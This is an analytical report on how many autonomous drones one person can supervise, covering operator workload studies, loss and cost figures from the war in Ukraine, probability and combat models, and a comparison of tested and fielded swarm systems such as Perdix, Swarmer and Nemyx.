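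When robots work separately, the effort of commanding them grows in proportion to their number. It grows faster if the operator has to coordinate them, and Taranta and colleagues give the example of switching between two robots that are pushing the corners of one box. A group command removes most of this work. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), which includes tests at an earlier OFFSET exercise, the user marks areas of interest on a tablet and the robots divide the exploration among themselves. The user marks each area once, whether five robots or 50 will explore it.

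Group commands raise fan-out only if the group can deal with its own problems. If each of ten drones gets stuck every 160 seconds on average, the group has a newly stuck drone every 16 seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds to free each one will never catch up. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview, Adams says one person can supervise many robots in large part because the machines recover by themselves. For example, a drone with a low battery could call for a replacement and fly home without involving the commander.

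An operator can instruct a group of machines at once but has to check each machine's decisions separately, because they depend on what that machine has seen in one place. Suppose that 50 rescue drones each raise one decision every ten minutes that a person ought to check. The operator has 600 / 50 = 12 seconds for each, with no time for anything else. Organising the drones into five groups could reduce 50 instructions to five, but the operator would still have 50 pictures to look at, and checking each one for a swimmer would take just as long.

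Even 12 seconds is optimistic, because decisions don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly ten seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 25 seconds before the operator starts looking. So although the operator seems to have a little time to spare, a drone that drops its life ring after ten seconds unless the operator cancels would usually have dropped it before the operator finished checking. With 25 drones, the average wait is less than four seconds.

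Problems also tend to occur at the same time. If a gust or a jammer affects all 50 drones at once and each needs ten seconds of attention, the last one waits more than eight minutes. Adams and colleagues saw something similar on a day with gusts of 28 miles per hour. Older drones began falling out of the sky almost immediately after launch, probably because of the wind, while the commander's display was not receiving the vehicles' positions. The commander first tried to call those drones back about six minutes after launch.

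### What a busy monitor misses

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much operators know about their drones. Six experienced pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a mixed reality headset, with 5, 10 and 15 drones in varying order. The drones flew themselves, but pilots could take over any of them and had to respond to collision warnings and lost satellite positions. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute.

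| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (1 is best) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (1 is best) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload reported by pilots (10 is highest) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots mostly kept track of the mission but lost track of individual drones. With only six pilots, the small differences between the results for ten and 15 drones mean little, but awareness of drone status dropped sharply once pilots had more than five. This drop did not show in the fleet's output. Ten drones covered almost twice as many points as five, and 15 covered about 480 of the 532 available. The fall in output per drone may be partly because the largest fleet was running out of points to cover.

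Poor awareness matters most when a person has to take control. Someone who has been watching an automatic system has to work out what it is doing before they can correct it, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Late information makes this worse. During one OFFSET shift, the team kept issuing tasks while vehicle positions reached the commander at least half a minute late, which the commander later described as "flying blind".

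Changes in a swarm's size also affect its operator. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated flocks with between 4 and 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. They tended to report a higher workload if the previous clip had shown slightly more drones than if it had shown the same number, and a lower workload if it had shown slightly fewer. Larger changes did not produce these differences in reported workload, but accuracy fell after larger increases and improved after larger decreases.

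Losing a few drones may therefore ease the operator's workload less than expected. However, the effects were modest and the task was artificial, since software could easily report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues also note that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

Attention also fades during long watches. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. The OFFSET study did not test this directly, but on the visitors' day the commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 on a 100-point scale in about two hours.

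Overtrust is harder to measure in a swarm, but it is easy to see how it could develop. The 50 rescue drones raise 300 decisions an hour. If 1 per cent are wrong, an operator who approves everything without looking will be right 297 times and wrong three times, and may never hear about the mistakes. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that a system which seems reliable encourages people to defer to it, and that passive monitoring is insufficient, but they give no measurements. The same operator can also intervene too often. Olsen and Wood found that users often didn't trust the robots to get past small obstacles and stepped in before the robots needed help. As a result, the researchers' first estimates of neglect time, made without users, were too high.

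### Alerts, better displays and shared roles

The most common remedy is monitoring by exception, in which software watches every machine and alerts the operator when something goes wrong. Several pilots in Xu and colleagues' study moved towards this when they had 15 drones. One said he would take manual control only if the autopilot couldn't solve the problem. This approach let the pilots keep a larger fleet working, although they knew less about each drone.

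Software can raise an alert only for a fault it can recognise. A drone can report a low battery, but it won't report that it has mistaken a tractor for a rocket launcher if its software has high confidence in the identification. Alerts are therefore much better at catching breakdowns than bad judgements, and an operator who relies on them entirely will miss this kind of mistake.

Displays can help by showing less information. In a study by Becker and colleagues, players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread finished faster than those who saw every robot. The team had expected players with less information to do worse, though early testers had found tracking 100 robots overwhelming. But the players were steering a group, and an average is a poor way to find one stray drone. An operator who has to steer the group and find individual drones needs a summary that can expand to show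 a single machine.

Switching between the two views can make pilots lose sight of the wider mission. Pilots complained of this in early versions of Xu and colleagues' display, which automatically zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it. The team replaced this with a gentler zoom. The pilots liked the final design, though some also wanted the drones grouped by building so that they could supervise each group as a unit. The study didn't compare the display with an ordinary screen, so it can't show how much the display improved the pilots' awareness.

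Sharing the work between people has had mixed results. Both commanders directed the swarm together in their team's last shift at Fort Campbell, dividing half of the town between them while another team used the other half. The sensors recorded only one of them, who was never in overload and felt the workload had fallen. The other felt it had risen, because they had to explain what they were doing and work out who had caused events near the boundary. Network failures also interrupted the shift, so it is weak evidence. In an experiment with several operators, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found that performance correlated with specialisation. Their simulations also suggested that operators may be more effective when working below full capacity, which fits the queueing example.

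Another option is to have a separate program check each action. In the system that Grosvenor and colleagues describe, a rules engine compares every consequential action with hard limits before a machine carries it out, while a person sets the limits and can override the system. Such a program can keep up with hundreds of machines. Grosvenor and colleagues warn that it has to be independent of the software it checks, because a learned model that checks its own proposals has the same blind spots both times. The program can enforce only the rules somebody has written, so it can stop a drone from entering a forbidden area but can't detect when a permitted search has become pointless.

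Annett and Giordano recommend mandatory human checkpoints when an operation escalates past a set threshold. These would actively involve a person, but only if they are rare enough for the person to think about each one. A checkpoint on every decision by the 50 rescue drones would bring back the 12-second limit.

### Monitoring 5, 50 and 500 units

The meaning of "monitored" has to change as a swarm grows. The table is based on the assumption that each unit raises one decision every ten minutes and that a person needs 30 seconds to check it properly.

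| Units | Time available per decision | Share of decisions one person can check | What the person can monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 minutes | All, using a quarter of their time | Each unit and each decision |
| 50 | 12 seconds | 40 per cent | Groups, alerts and a sample of decisions |
| 500 | 1.2 seconds | 4 per cent | The swarm as a whole, its limits and a small sample |

An operator can know what each of five units is doing and still have time to plan. Xu and colleagues' results support this, and most of their professional pilots considered five drones realistic for actual flights. But if the units make serious decisions every minute instead of every ten, checking even five would take more time than one person has.

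An operator who does nothing else can check 120 of the 300 decisions that 50 units make each hour, so any single mistake has a 60 per cent chance of going unnoticed. Sampling is good at revealing recurring faults, though. If bad software spoils one decision in ten, checking 20 at random takes ten minutes and gives the operator an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad decision. Sampling isn't enough for decisions where a mistake would be unacceptable. The units have to wait for a person to approve those, and the designer has to keep them rare.

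With 500 units, checking every decision would take 25 people working without a break. One person can set limits, watch the overall pattern, respond to the most serious alerts and halt the swarm, while software checks individual actions. This arrangement may or may not satisfy a legal duty of human judgement. A random sample of 20 decisions is just as likely to reveal the software fault as it was with 50 units, because the chance depends on the sample size, not the swarm size. However, the larger swarm would do ten times as much harm during the ten minutes of checking, making about 50 bad decisions instead of about five.

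## What losses the designs assume

One person watching 500 units can check only a small sample of their decisions, so some drones will crash from mistakes nobody caught in time. Others will be lost to enemy fire, jamming and breakdowns. Supporters of large swarms often reply that these losses don't matter. This assumes that the units are cheap, any unit can do another's job, factories can replace the losses, one loss doesn't make others more likely, and the controller survives. Most of the evidence on cost and production comes from the war in Ukraine. Simple probability shows what happens when many drones fail together or the controller goes down.

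### Attritable and expendable drones

An expendable drone is one its owner intends to lose, such as an attack drone that explodes on its target. An attritable drone is designed for repeated use but is cheap enough that its owner accepts losing it. DSIAC's *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), a report for the US Department of Defense, describes a spectrum from expendable aircraft to crewed ones, which the owner plans to get back.

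The cost per flight of an attritable drone depends on how often it returns. A $10,000 drone that comes back nine times out of ten makes ten flights on average, at $1,000 each. One that comes back only half the time averages two flights, at $5,000 each.

US officials use "attritable" for systems with a wide range of prices. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Air Force suggested in 2020 that an attritable aircraft could cost between $2 million and $20 million, while the Army has applied the word to systems costing about $501,000. In 2024 a congressional committee complained that the Pentagon's definition "remains ambiguous". The Pentagon has also bought the Switchblade 600 under a programme for attritable systems, although it normally destroys itself on its target.

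A July 2026 essay in Small Wars Journal argues that replacement cost is too narrow a test because losing a drone also has military and political consequences. A government that thinks of its drones as disposable may enter a conflict more readily. A drone that lands intact in enemy territory could also reveal the software that all the others run.

### What a cheap drone costs per hit

The most detailed public breakdown of losses comes from a former Slovak officer who served for six months with a Ukrainian attack team. The team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small and mostly single-use aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, recorded how the team's flights ended:

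| Outcome | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Drone hit its target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| Drone hit its target but the warhead failed | About 10% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down | About 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | At least 3% |
| Everything else, such as flat batteries and crashes into trees | About 10% (the remainder) |

Jamming and interference therefore ended about 37 per cent of flights. Jajcay gives no figure for drones shot down, so the last row includes any losses to enemy fire. The table leaves out drones that never flew. About a quarter of the drones delivered had a fault that prevented take-off, though the team could sometimes fix it. If the team had fixed none, 100 delivered drones would have produced about 32 hits.

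Each flight used about $500 of equipment, which works out at roughly $1,160 per hit. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so a mortar crew could fire at least 11 shells for the price of one drone hit. Most of the team's targets had already been hit by another weapon, and Jajcay couldn't remember one that was out of mortar range. He advises NATO armies to buy mortars instead, plus a smaller number of better and more expensive attack drones. The US Marines similarly picked two systems that cost much more than ordinary FPV drones, partly because of supply and maintenance, according to A May article in Small Wars Journal (2026).

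Jajcay's figures describe one team in 2024 and 2025, but a rough national estimate is close to them. The National's *West poorly equipped for future drone wars* (2025) reports that Ukraine used about 9,000 drones on an average day, or some 280,000 a month. Forces News (2026) reports Ukraine's claim that its drones hit 107,000 targets in December 2025. Together, these figures give about 38 hits per 100 drones. The match may be partly luck, because the daily figure includes reconnaissance drones and a reusable bomber can hit several targets.

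Long-range attacks lose a much higher share. Watling, Staykov and colleagues interviewed Ukrainian officers about strikes inside Russia for *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises the results. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended site, about ten arrive. The drones cost between $20,000 and $80,000 each, so each arrival costs between $200,000 and $1.2 million. The summary doesn't separate drones that Russia shot down from those it jammed or those that broke down.

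Even $1.2 million may be a good price if the drone hits something valuable enough. Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia's billion-dollar air defenses* points out that Russia may fire a $300,000 missile at a $50,000 drone, and that repairing a refinery after a successful hit can cost billions. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) notes, however, that refineries are relatively easy to repair and hardened factories are difficult to damage at all.

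### Whether one drone can do another's job

In the river mission, two of the twelve drones carry weapons. The commander can lose two of the ten unarmed drones and still close the gaps, but cannot attack after losing both armed ones. If each drone has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, there is a 9 per cent chance of losing both armed drones, however many of the others survive.

Ukraine's fleet is much more varied. CSIS counts around 400 types of drone in use. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, traces part of this variety to volunteers who built drones of uneven quality, with inconsistent operating procedures, in home workshops when the army was short of money. A pilot who loses one drone may therefore be unable to use the nearest spare.

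Variety also has advantages. OSW notes that scattered workshops reduce the risk of a Russian strike destroying production, and a jammer that defeats one model may not affect another. Identical drones can easily replace each other, but they tend to share weaknesses, so one fault is more likely to disable them all.

### Replacing the losses

In 2023 RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. By March 2026, Petraeus and Flanagan estimated that operators in Ukraine were launching 200,000 remotely controlled drones a month. Many of these are single-use, so the launch figure is closer to a count of drones used up than of drones lost by accident.

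Ukrainian production has grown even faster. Petraeus and Flanagan put it at 3.5 million drones for 2025. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 President Zelensky put output at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million. These estimates may not count the same things, and Zelensky has an interest in a high number, but procurement figures also show rapid growth. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and that deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times.

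Ukraine can replace drones at a rate most armies could not sustain for long. The National reports that Britain had received 6,000 FPV drones in 2025, about as many as Ukraine would use in 16 hours.

The supply of parts is less secure. According to CFR, nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and by 2025 the share was still about 38 per cent. Both sides also buy most of their fibre-optic cable from China, often from the same suppliers. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to around $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Russia depends more heavily than Ukraine on cable-guided drones and can no longer use as many of them as before.

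The United States has found mass production harder. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of attritable autonomous machines within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) describes the aim as spreading combat power over many inexpensive systems, so that an enemy would have to spend more to stop each one than it cost. The report cites a former defence official who said only hundreds were in service by summer 2025.

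Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, dispute the impression this leaves in *Move Fast and Scale*. They put the programme's cost at about $1 billion and say that, according to the same official, thousands more machines were on contract when he left in June 2025. They acknowledge that they don't know whether Replicator met its target by the end of August. It probably didn't, since deliveries would have had to rise from hundreds to thousands in about two months.

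Later programmes are larger. *The US Military’s $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China* (Brest, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 30,000 small drones after a contest in February 2026 and had received most of them by late October. It ordered another 60,000 after a second contest. Both orders average about $5,000 per drone, ten times the cost of one of Jajcay's flights. Headline totals can overstate the number of attack drones. In November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East, but only about 1,300 were attack drones and over 24,000 were counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

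### The chance that enough drones survive

Suppose that a commander launches 60 surveillance drones and needs at least 40 of them to survive long enough to watch an area. Each has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, and the loss of one has no effect on the others. On average 42 survive, but the number varies. The chance of having enough is the sum of the chances of exactly 40, exactly 41 and so on up to 60 survivors:

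P = Σ C(60, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 40 to 60

C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 60 drones survive. The chance that enough drones survive is about 76 per cent with 60 drones and 99 per cent with 70.

A swarm may also suffer a common-cause loss, a single event that disables every drone, such as a software fault, a storm or a jammer that blocks the satellite signals they all need. The commander has enough drones only if no such event happens and enough of them survive the ordinary dangers. If the event has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance that 60 drones will be enough is 0.9 × 0.762, or about 69 per cent.

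| Drones launched | Chance of 40 survivors, independent losses only | With a 10% chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 76% | 69% |
| 70 | 99% | 89% |
| 80 | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 90% |

If a single event has a 10 per cent chance of disabling every drone, adding drones cannot raise the mission's chance of success above 90 per cent. A commander who assumes that drones are lost independently of each other would think a mission with 80 drones was almost certain to succeed, when it would fail one time in ten.

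Losses can be linked without any single disaster. If each drone has a 90 per cent chance of surviving on half of all days and a 50 per cent chance on the rest, the average survival rate is still 70 per cent. But the chance of having at least 40 of the 60 drones left falls from roughly 76 per cent to about 50 per cent, because enough drones almost always survive on good days and almost never do on bad ones. The commander would need to start with 80 drones to bring the chance back to roughly 76 per cent.

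Real drones do fail together, as they did at the Fourth of July show and when SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users. An enemy can also learn to defeat a whole class of weapon over time. Militarnyi reports that the share of Ukraine's guided GMLRS rockets that hit fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025, as Russian defences adapted. A planner who used the 2022 figure in 2025 would have fired far too few rockets.

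Designers can raise the 90 per cent limit by using two types of drone that don't share weaknesses, provided there are enough of each type to do the job alone. With 70 of each type, or 140 drones in total, and an independent 10 per cent chance of losing each type entirely, the mission succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. Splitting the original 60 drones into two groups of 30 would not raise the limit, because neither group could supply 40 survivors alone.

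### Losing the controller

A single controller limits the chance of success in the same way. If the swarm can't work without the controller, and the controller has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, 60 drones again have about a 69 per cent chance of success, and adding more drones can't raise that above 90 per cent. If the mission also faces the 10 per cent chance of losing every drone, the limit falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.

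This makes the controller an attractive target. An enemy who can't afford to shoot down hundreds of cheap drones may be able to find the ground station that directs them. Among other improvements, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich recommend backup controllers, which are very effective if they fail independently. If two controllers each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, both will fail only 1 per cent of the time, which raises the controller's limit to 99 per cent. A third raises it to 99.9 per cent.

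The backups have to be separate, though. If one mission in 50 suffers a fault that disables all the controllers at once, such as a bad software update, at most 98 per cent of missions can keep a working controller, even with 100 backups. An enemy that finds one command post may also easily find a second if it is on the same hill or has the same distinctive radio signal.

Hybrid control can also raise the limit, because the units can continue without the centre. If they complete half of the missions in which they lose their only controller, the limit rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Local autonomy can therefore be useful even if it works less well than central control.

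### The mathematics of numbers

The formal argument for large forces goes back to Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published equations for combat losses during the First World War. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, and let a and b be the rate at which each unit destroys enemy units:

dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If A and B are the sizes of the two sides and a and b are the effectiveness of each side's units, then aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, which is why this is called the square law. If 100 drones fight 50 equally good ones to the end, the larger side has √(100² − 50²), or about 87, left, so it loses about 13. To fight the larger side to a draw, each of the 50 drones would have to be four times as effective as an opposing drone.

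The square law assumes that every unit can attack any enemy unit and switches to a new target as soon as the old one is gone. If the units fight separate duels, Lanchester's linear law applies, and the 100 drones lose 50 to destroy 50. The advantage of numbers therefore depends on coordination. Drones lose much of it if they can't tell each other where the enemy is or if they attack the same target several times. The square law also fits single-use drones badly, because each can attack only once.

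The historical evidence for Lanchester's laws is mixed. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that the square law closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima, but he had little information about daily Japanese strength. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) tested the laws on detailed records from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes and found that none fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others.

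Mass drone attacks are closer to the salvo model, which the US naval officer Wayne Hughes developed for ships that fire missiles at each other. In the model's simplest form, the number of ships lost is the number of accurate missiles that the defenders fail to stop, divided by the number of hits needed to disable one ship. If an air defence system can stop 90 drones before it runs out of missiles, 10 drones get through in an attack by 100 and 30 in an attack by 120, so a fifth more drones brings three times as many hits. If the defence instead stops 90 per cent of any attack, the extra 20 drones add only two hits.

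Ukraine's tactics fit the salvo model. Militarnyi reports that Ukraine often sends more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the defences before it launches cruise missiles or larger drones. Russia has also been firing some short-range missiles faster than it can make them. But the estimate that about ten of every 100 to 150 drones arrive is too rough to show whether the defences stop a fixed number of drones or a fixed share of them. The model has also had few historical tests. Michael Armstrong and Michael Powell (2005) applied it to the Battle of the Coral Sea in 1942, but they had to calibrate it with data from that battle, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model predicts.

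### The argument that cheap autonomous units will win

*Drone Wars Endgame*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, extends the argument for large numbers to an imagined army made up entirely of a few types of autonomous flying machines. Small reconnaissance drones find targets and share what they see through a network, while other drones carry rifles, explosives or a single missile. Larger drones bring ammunition and recharge the small ones. The drones would need to exchange few messages and could send them by laser, so jamming would have little effect.

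The argument is mainly economic. An aircraft's missile may cost about $1 million, while the most expensive type of drone, the supply drone, might cost $100,000. The defender therefore runs out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. The author expects a drone force to defeat a much stronger conventional army at a fraction of the cost. If both sides had one, dug-in defenders would have the advantage.

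Range is the design's weakest point. The small battery-powered drones need supply drones to carry fuel and ammunition across perhaps 1,000 kilometres. Aircraft flying too high for the army's missiles could attack the larger supply drones and leave the small ones to run out of power. The author had argued that bombs would be ineffective because every unit could move, but accepted in a December 2025 update that glide bombs, which aircraft can release from far away, are still a problem.

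Payload is another constraint. Jajcay's drones carried at most 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The post's rifle-carrying drone has to reach 200 kilometres per hour in one second to dodge bullets. That means accelerating at nearly six times the acceleration of gravity, which is impossible for a drone whose motors can lift only twice its weight. According to the update, such drones haven't caught on, and the missile-carrying type is less favoured or obsolete because ordinary FPV drones can now destroy tanks without it. That reason supports the wider argument.

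Defenders can also use weapons cheaper than a $1 million missile. The author now thinks that radar-guided guns could work, especially in open country. Ukraine has built small drones that intercept other drones. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that Ukraine intercepted 89 per cent of Russia's long-range drones in April 2026, but 722 still got past. Many of the drones that Ukraine stops are decoys. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches in December 2025, about 40 per cent of them decoys.

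Neither side has kept the advantage for long. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine's interceptors gained the upper hand in the spring and Russia then switched to faster, jet-powered drones. Russia launched around 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. The contest is now between cheap interceptors and cheap drones, so the price of missiles no longer decides it. RUSI's Justin Bronk warns Western forces not to rely on drones as heavily as Ukraine does (Forces News, *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*).

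The most direct objection to decentralised control is the cost of onboard computing. A single-use drone that finds its own target destroys its processor when it attacks, whereas a computer on the ground can direct the next drone. *Drone Wars Endgame* predicted that autonomy would replace the pilot's link. Its update expresses surprise that so many drones still trail fibre-optic cables, and asks whether onboard AI will ever fully replace the cables, given the price of chips and the availability of human pilots.

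Jajcay's figures show roughly what such a processor would be worth. About 68 per cent of the flights that didn't fail through jamming or interference ended in a successful hit. If a processor made every drone immune to both, the team could spend about $790 per flight, instead of $500, and still pay the same $1,160 per hit. The processor is therefore worth buying for up to about $290, if it does everything else as well as a pilot. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reports that autonomous attack drones are now hitting Russian supply lines on a large scale, which suggests that onboard AI is more often worth its price.

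The $290 estimate leaves out the value of the team's time. CSIS finds that a single FPV strike typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. A processor that let the same people launch several drones at once could be worth much more than $290, particularly to an army that has more drones than trained pilots.

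## What tested and fielded systems do

Several companies make software that lets one crew launch several drones at once. Soldiers who use it in Ukraine usually send three drones at a time, although the companies' publicity describes swarms of dozens or hundreds. Published accounts allow a rough comparison of real systems on five questions: how many units fly together, who picks the target, who divides the tasks, what happens when the link drops, and how many people give the orders. The source of each answer matters, because most come from companies and armed forces that want to look advanced.

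### A hundred drones in 2016

In October 2016, 103 Perdix drones flew as a swarm in a test over China Lake, California. Few military swarms since then have been larger. When the Pentagon announced the test the following January, it said the drones had no leader, made decisions collectively and could adjust when one joined or left the group.

The Perdix drones carried no weapons, so nobody had to decide whether to trust them to attack a target. They flew over a US Navy test range, with no enemy trying to bring them down. The test is therefore good evidence that a large group can organise its own flight, but little evidence of how such a group would perform in an attack.

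### Small groups in Ukraine

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software for groups of drones that typically consist of one scout and two bombers. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on how these groups work. The operator marks a search area and orders an attack once the scout locates a target. The bombers then coordinate to set which goes first and when to release their bombs.

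They base this on their distance from the target and their remaining battery power and bombs, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, another summary of the same report. They keep attacking until they recognise that they have destroyed the target. To make enemy interference harder, the operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, so an order to abort the mission may be delayed by up to a minute.

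Accounts differ on what the operator does. According to Cherevko, the scout identifies the target and the operator orders the attack. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a survey The Straits Times republished from The Economist, the operator uses the scout to find the target and the bombers then attack it automatically.

Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, leaves more of the work to the operator. Drones find their own way to a chosen area and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until they receive instructions to strike targets the operator has identified. A Ukrainian national guardsman told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which can move too fast for soldiers to stop with individual drones. The benefit he describes comes from having several drones ready at once, and doesn't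 require them to make decisions about the attack.

Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight. The Straits Times reports that each has wings of a different colour, which shows its place in the order of attack. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the second most important. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it switches to the red drone's target.

### One operator and several armed drones

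In January 2026 one operator used three armed drones to attack three separate targets at Camp Blanding, a military base in Florida. Auterion (2026), the US company whose Nemyx software coordinated the drones, called this the first live-fire demonstration of its kind with small attritable drones. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force. The software navigated, kept the drones in formation and out of each other's way, and guided them to their targets. The targets were inflatable tanks, but Auterion described the environment as "contested" and realistic.

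Nemyx runs on every drone in the group. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told The Economist that the drones attack targets in order of priority and that if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. According to the Polish technology site Chip.pl, a drone that loses contact with the operator continues its task. If the operator authorised the strike before losing contact, the drone makes no new decision about whom to attack, but nobody can call it back.

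InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of an August report by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes another Auterion demonstration, on a farm in Maryland. Five small quadcopters flew in a V formation towards a working British tank from 1984. The operator marked five points on the lead drone's picture of the tank and pressed one button. Each drone then flew the last 200 metres by itself, locked onto its own point. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, hit the tank one after another.

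Meier told Manson that drones with Auterion's technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that AI had helped to identify the target in hundreds of them. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said he couldn't comment. Those drones flew one at a time, so the strikes aren't evidence about swarms. Chip.pl reported in January that Auterion expected a Nemyx swarm to enter combat in Ukraine within months, but Manson's report suggests that this hadn't happened by August.

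The Florida strike was a preview of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme that tests competing companies' swarms about every three months. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) lists the requirements for the June round. Each company had to fly at least four drones at once, and the Pentagon wanted decentralised control, so that losing one machine wouldn't stop the rest. Officials asked for "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm, but also for "meaningful human command". They acknowledged that the United States lacked the inventory and doctrine for massed, coordinated robotic systems. After the June trials, a Pentagon official told Manson that no company could yet do everything the programme needed, so the department planned to combine the work of several.

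### Atlas and the Pentagon's orchestrator

China's Atlas system is reportedly much larger. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, a launch vehicle carries 48 drones and a command vehicle can manage up to 96, or two full launchers. The state broadcaster CCTV compared this to one person flying 100 kites on a single string. In its footage of three similar-looking targets, Atlas reportedly identified the command vehicle and sent drones to attack it. The drones are said to share information and adjust their positions without waiting for instructions.

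SlashGear points out that all public information about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts with links to the state. The figure of 96 is a stated capacity, which a staged attack on three targets would not test. If the footage is accurate, Atlas itself chose among possible targets, which Nemyx did not do in Florida or Maryland. But people had put those targets in a prepared strike zone with no civilians or decoys.

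In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit launched a competition, with up to $100 million in awards, for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. This software would turn a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into actions by a fleet of different kinds of machine (DIU, 2026). According to Breaking Defense (2026), each drone currently needs at least one trained operator to direct it constantly during all but the most basic tasks.

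On 19 November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. The software is meant to let one operator direct different kinds of uncrewed vehicle "across multiple domains", such as air and sea, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and assessed whether each reduced the operator's workload. The Pentagon will publish the results when the competition ends. Until then, there is no public figure for how many vehicles one person has directed with the software.

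If the orchestrator works out separate instructions for every vehicle, it is a central planner, however independent the vehicles are. If it misinterprets an order, it could then pass the same mistake to all of them. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the offices behind the competition, said the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". That will be difficult with a large fleet. In tests by Xu and colleagues, pilots knew much less about the status of individual drones when they had ten than when they had five.

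### The systems compared

In the table, the word in brackets shows who supplied each fact. "Military" includes defence officials, and "reporter" means a journalist stated the fact without attributing it to anyone else.

| System | Units together | Who picks the target | Who divides the tasks | If the link drops | People giving orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 test | 103 (military) | No attack | The drones (military) | Not published | Not published |
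| Swarmer, in combat | Usually 3, up to 8 (military) | A person orders the attack (maker, military) | The drones choose their order and timing (maker) | Needs contact only once a minute (reporter); response to a total loss not published | Crew of 3 (reporter) |
| Pasika | Not published | The operator (reporter) | Apparently the operator (reporter) | Not published | Not published |
| V2U | Not published | A ranking of targets; who sets it is not published (reporter) | Wing colours set the order (reporter) | Not published | Not published |
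| Nemyx, Florida test | 3 (maker) | The operator (maker) | The drones, in order of priority (maker) | Each drone continues its task (reporter) | 1 (maker) |
| Nemyx, Maryland demonstration | 5 (reporter) | The operator (reporter) | The operator marks one point per drone (reporter) | Not published | 1 (reporter) |
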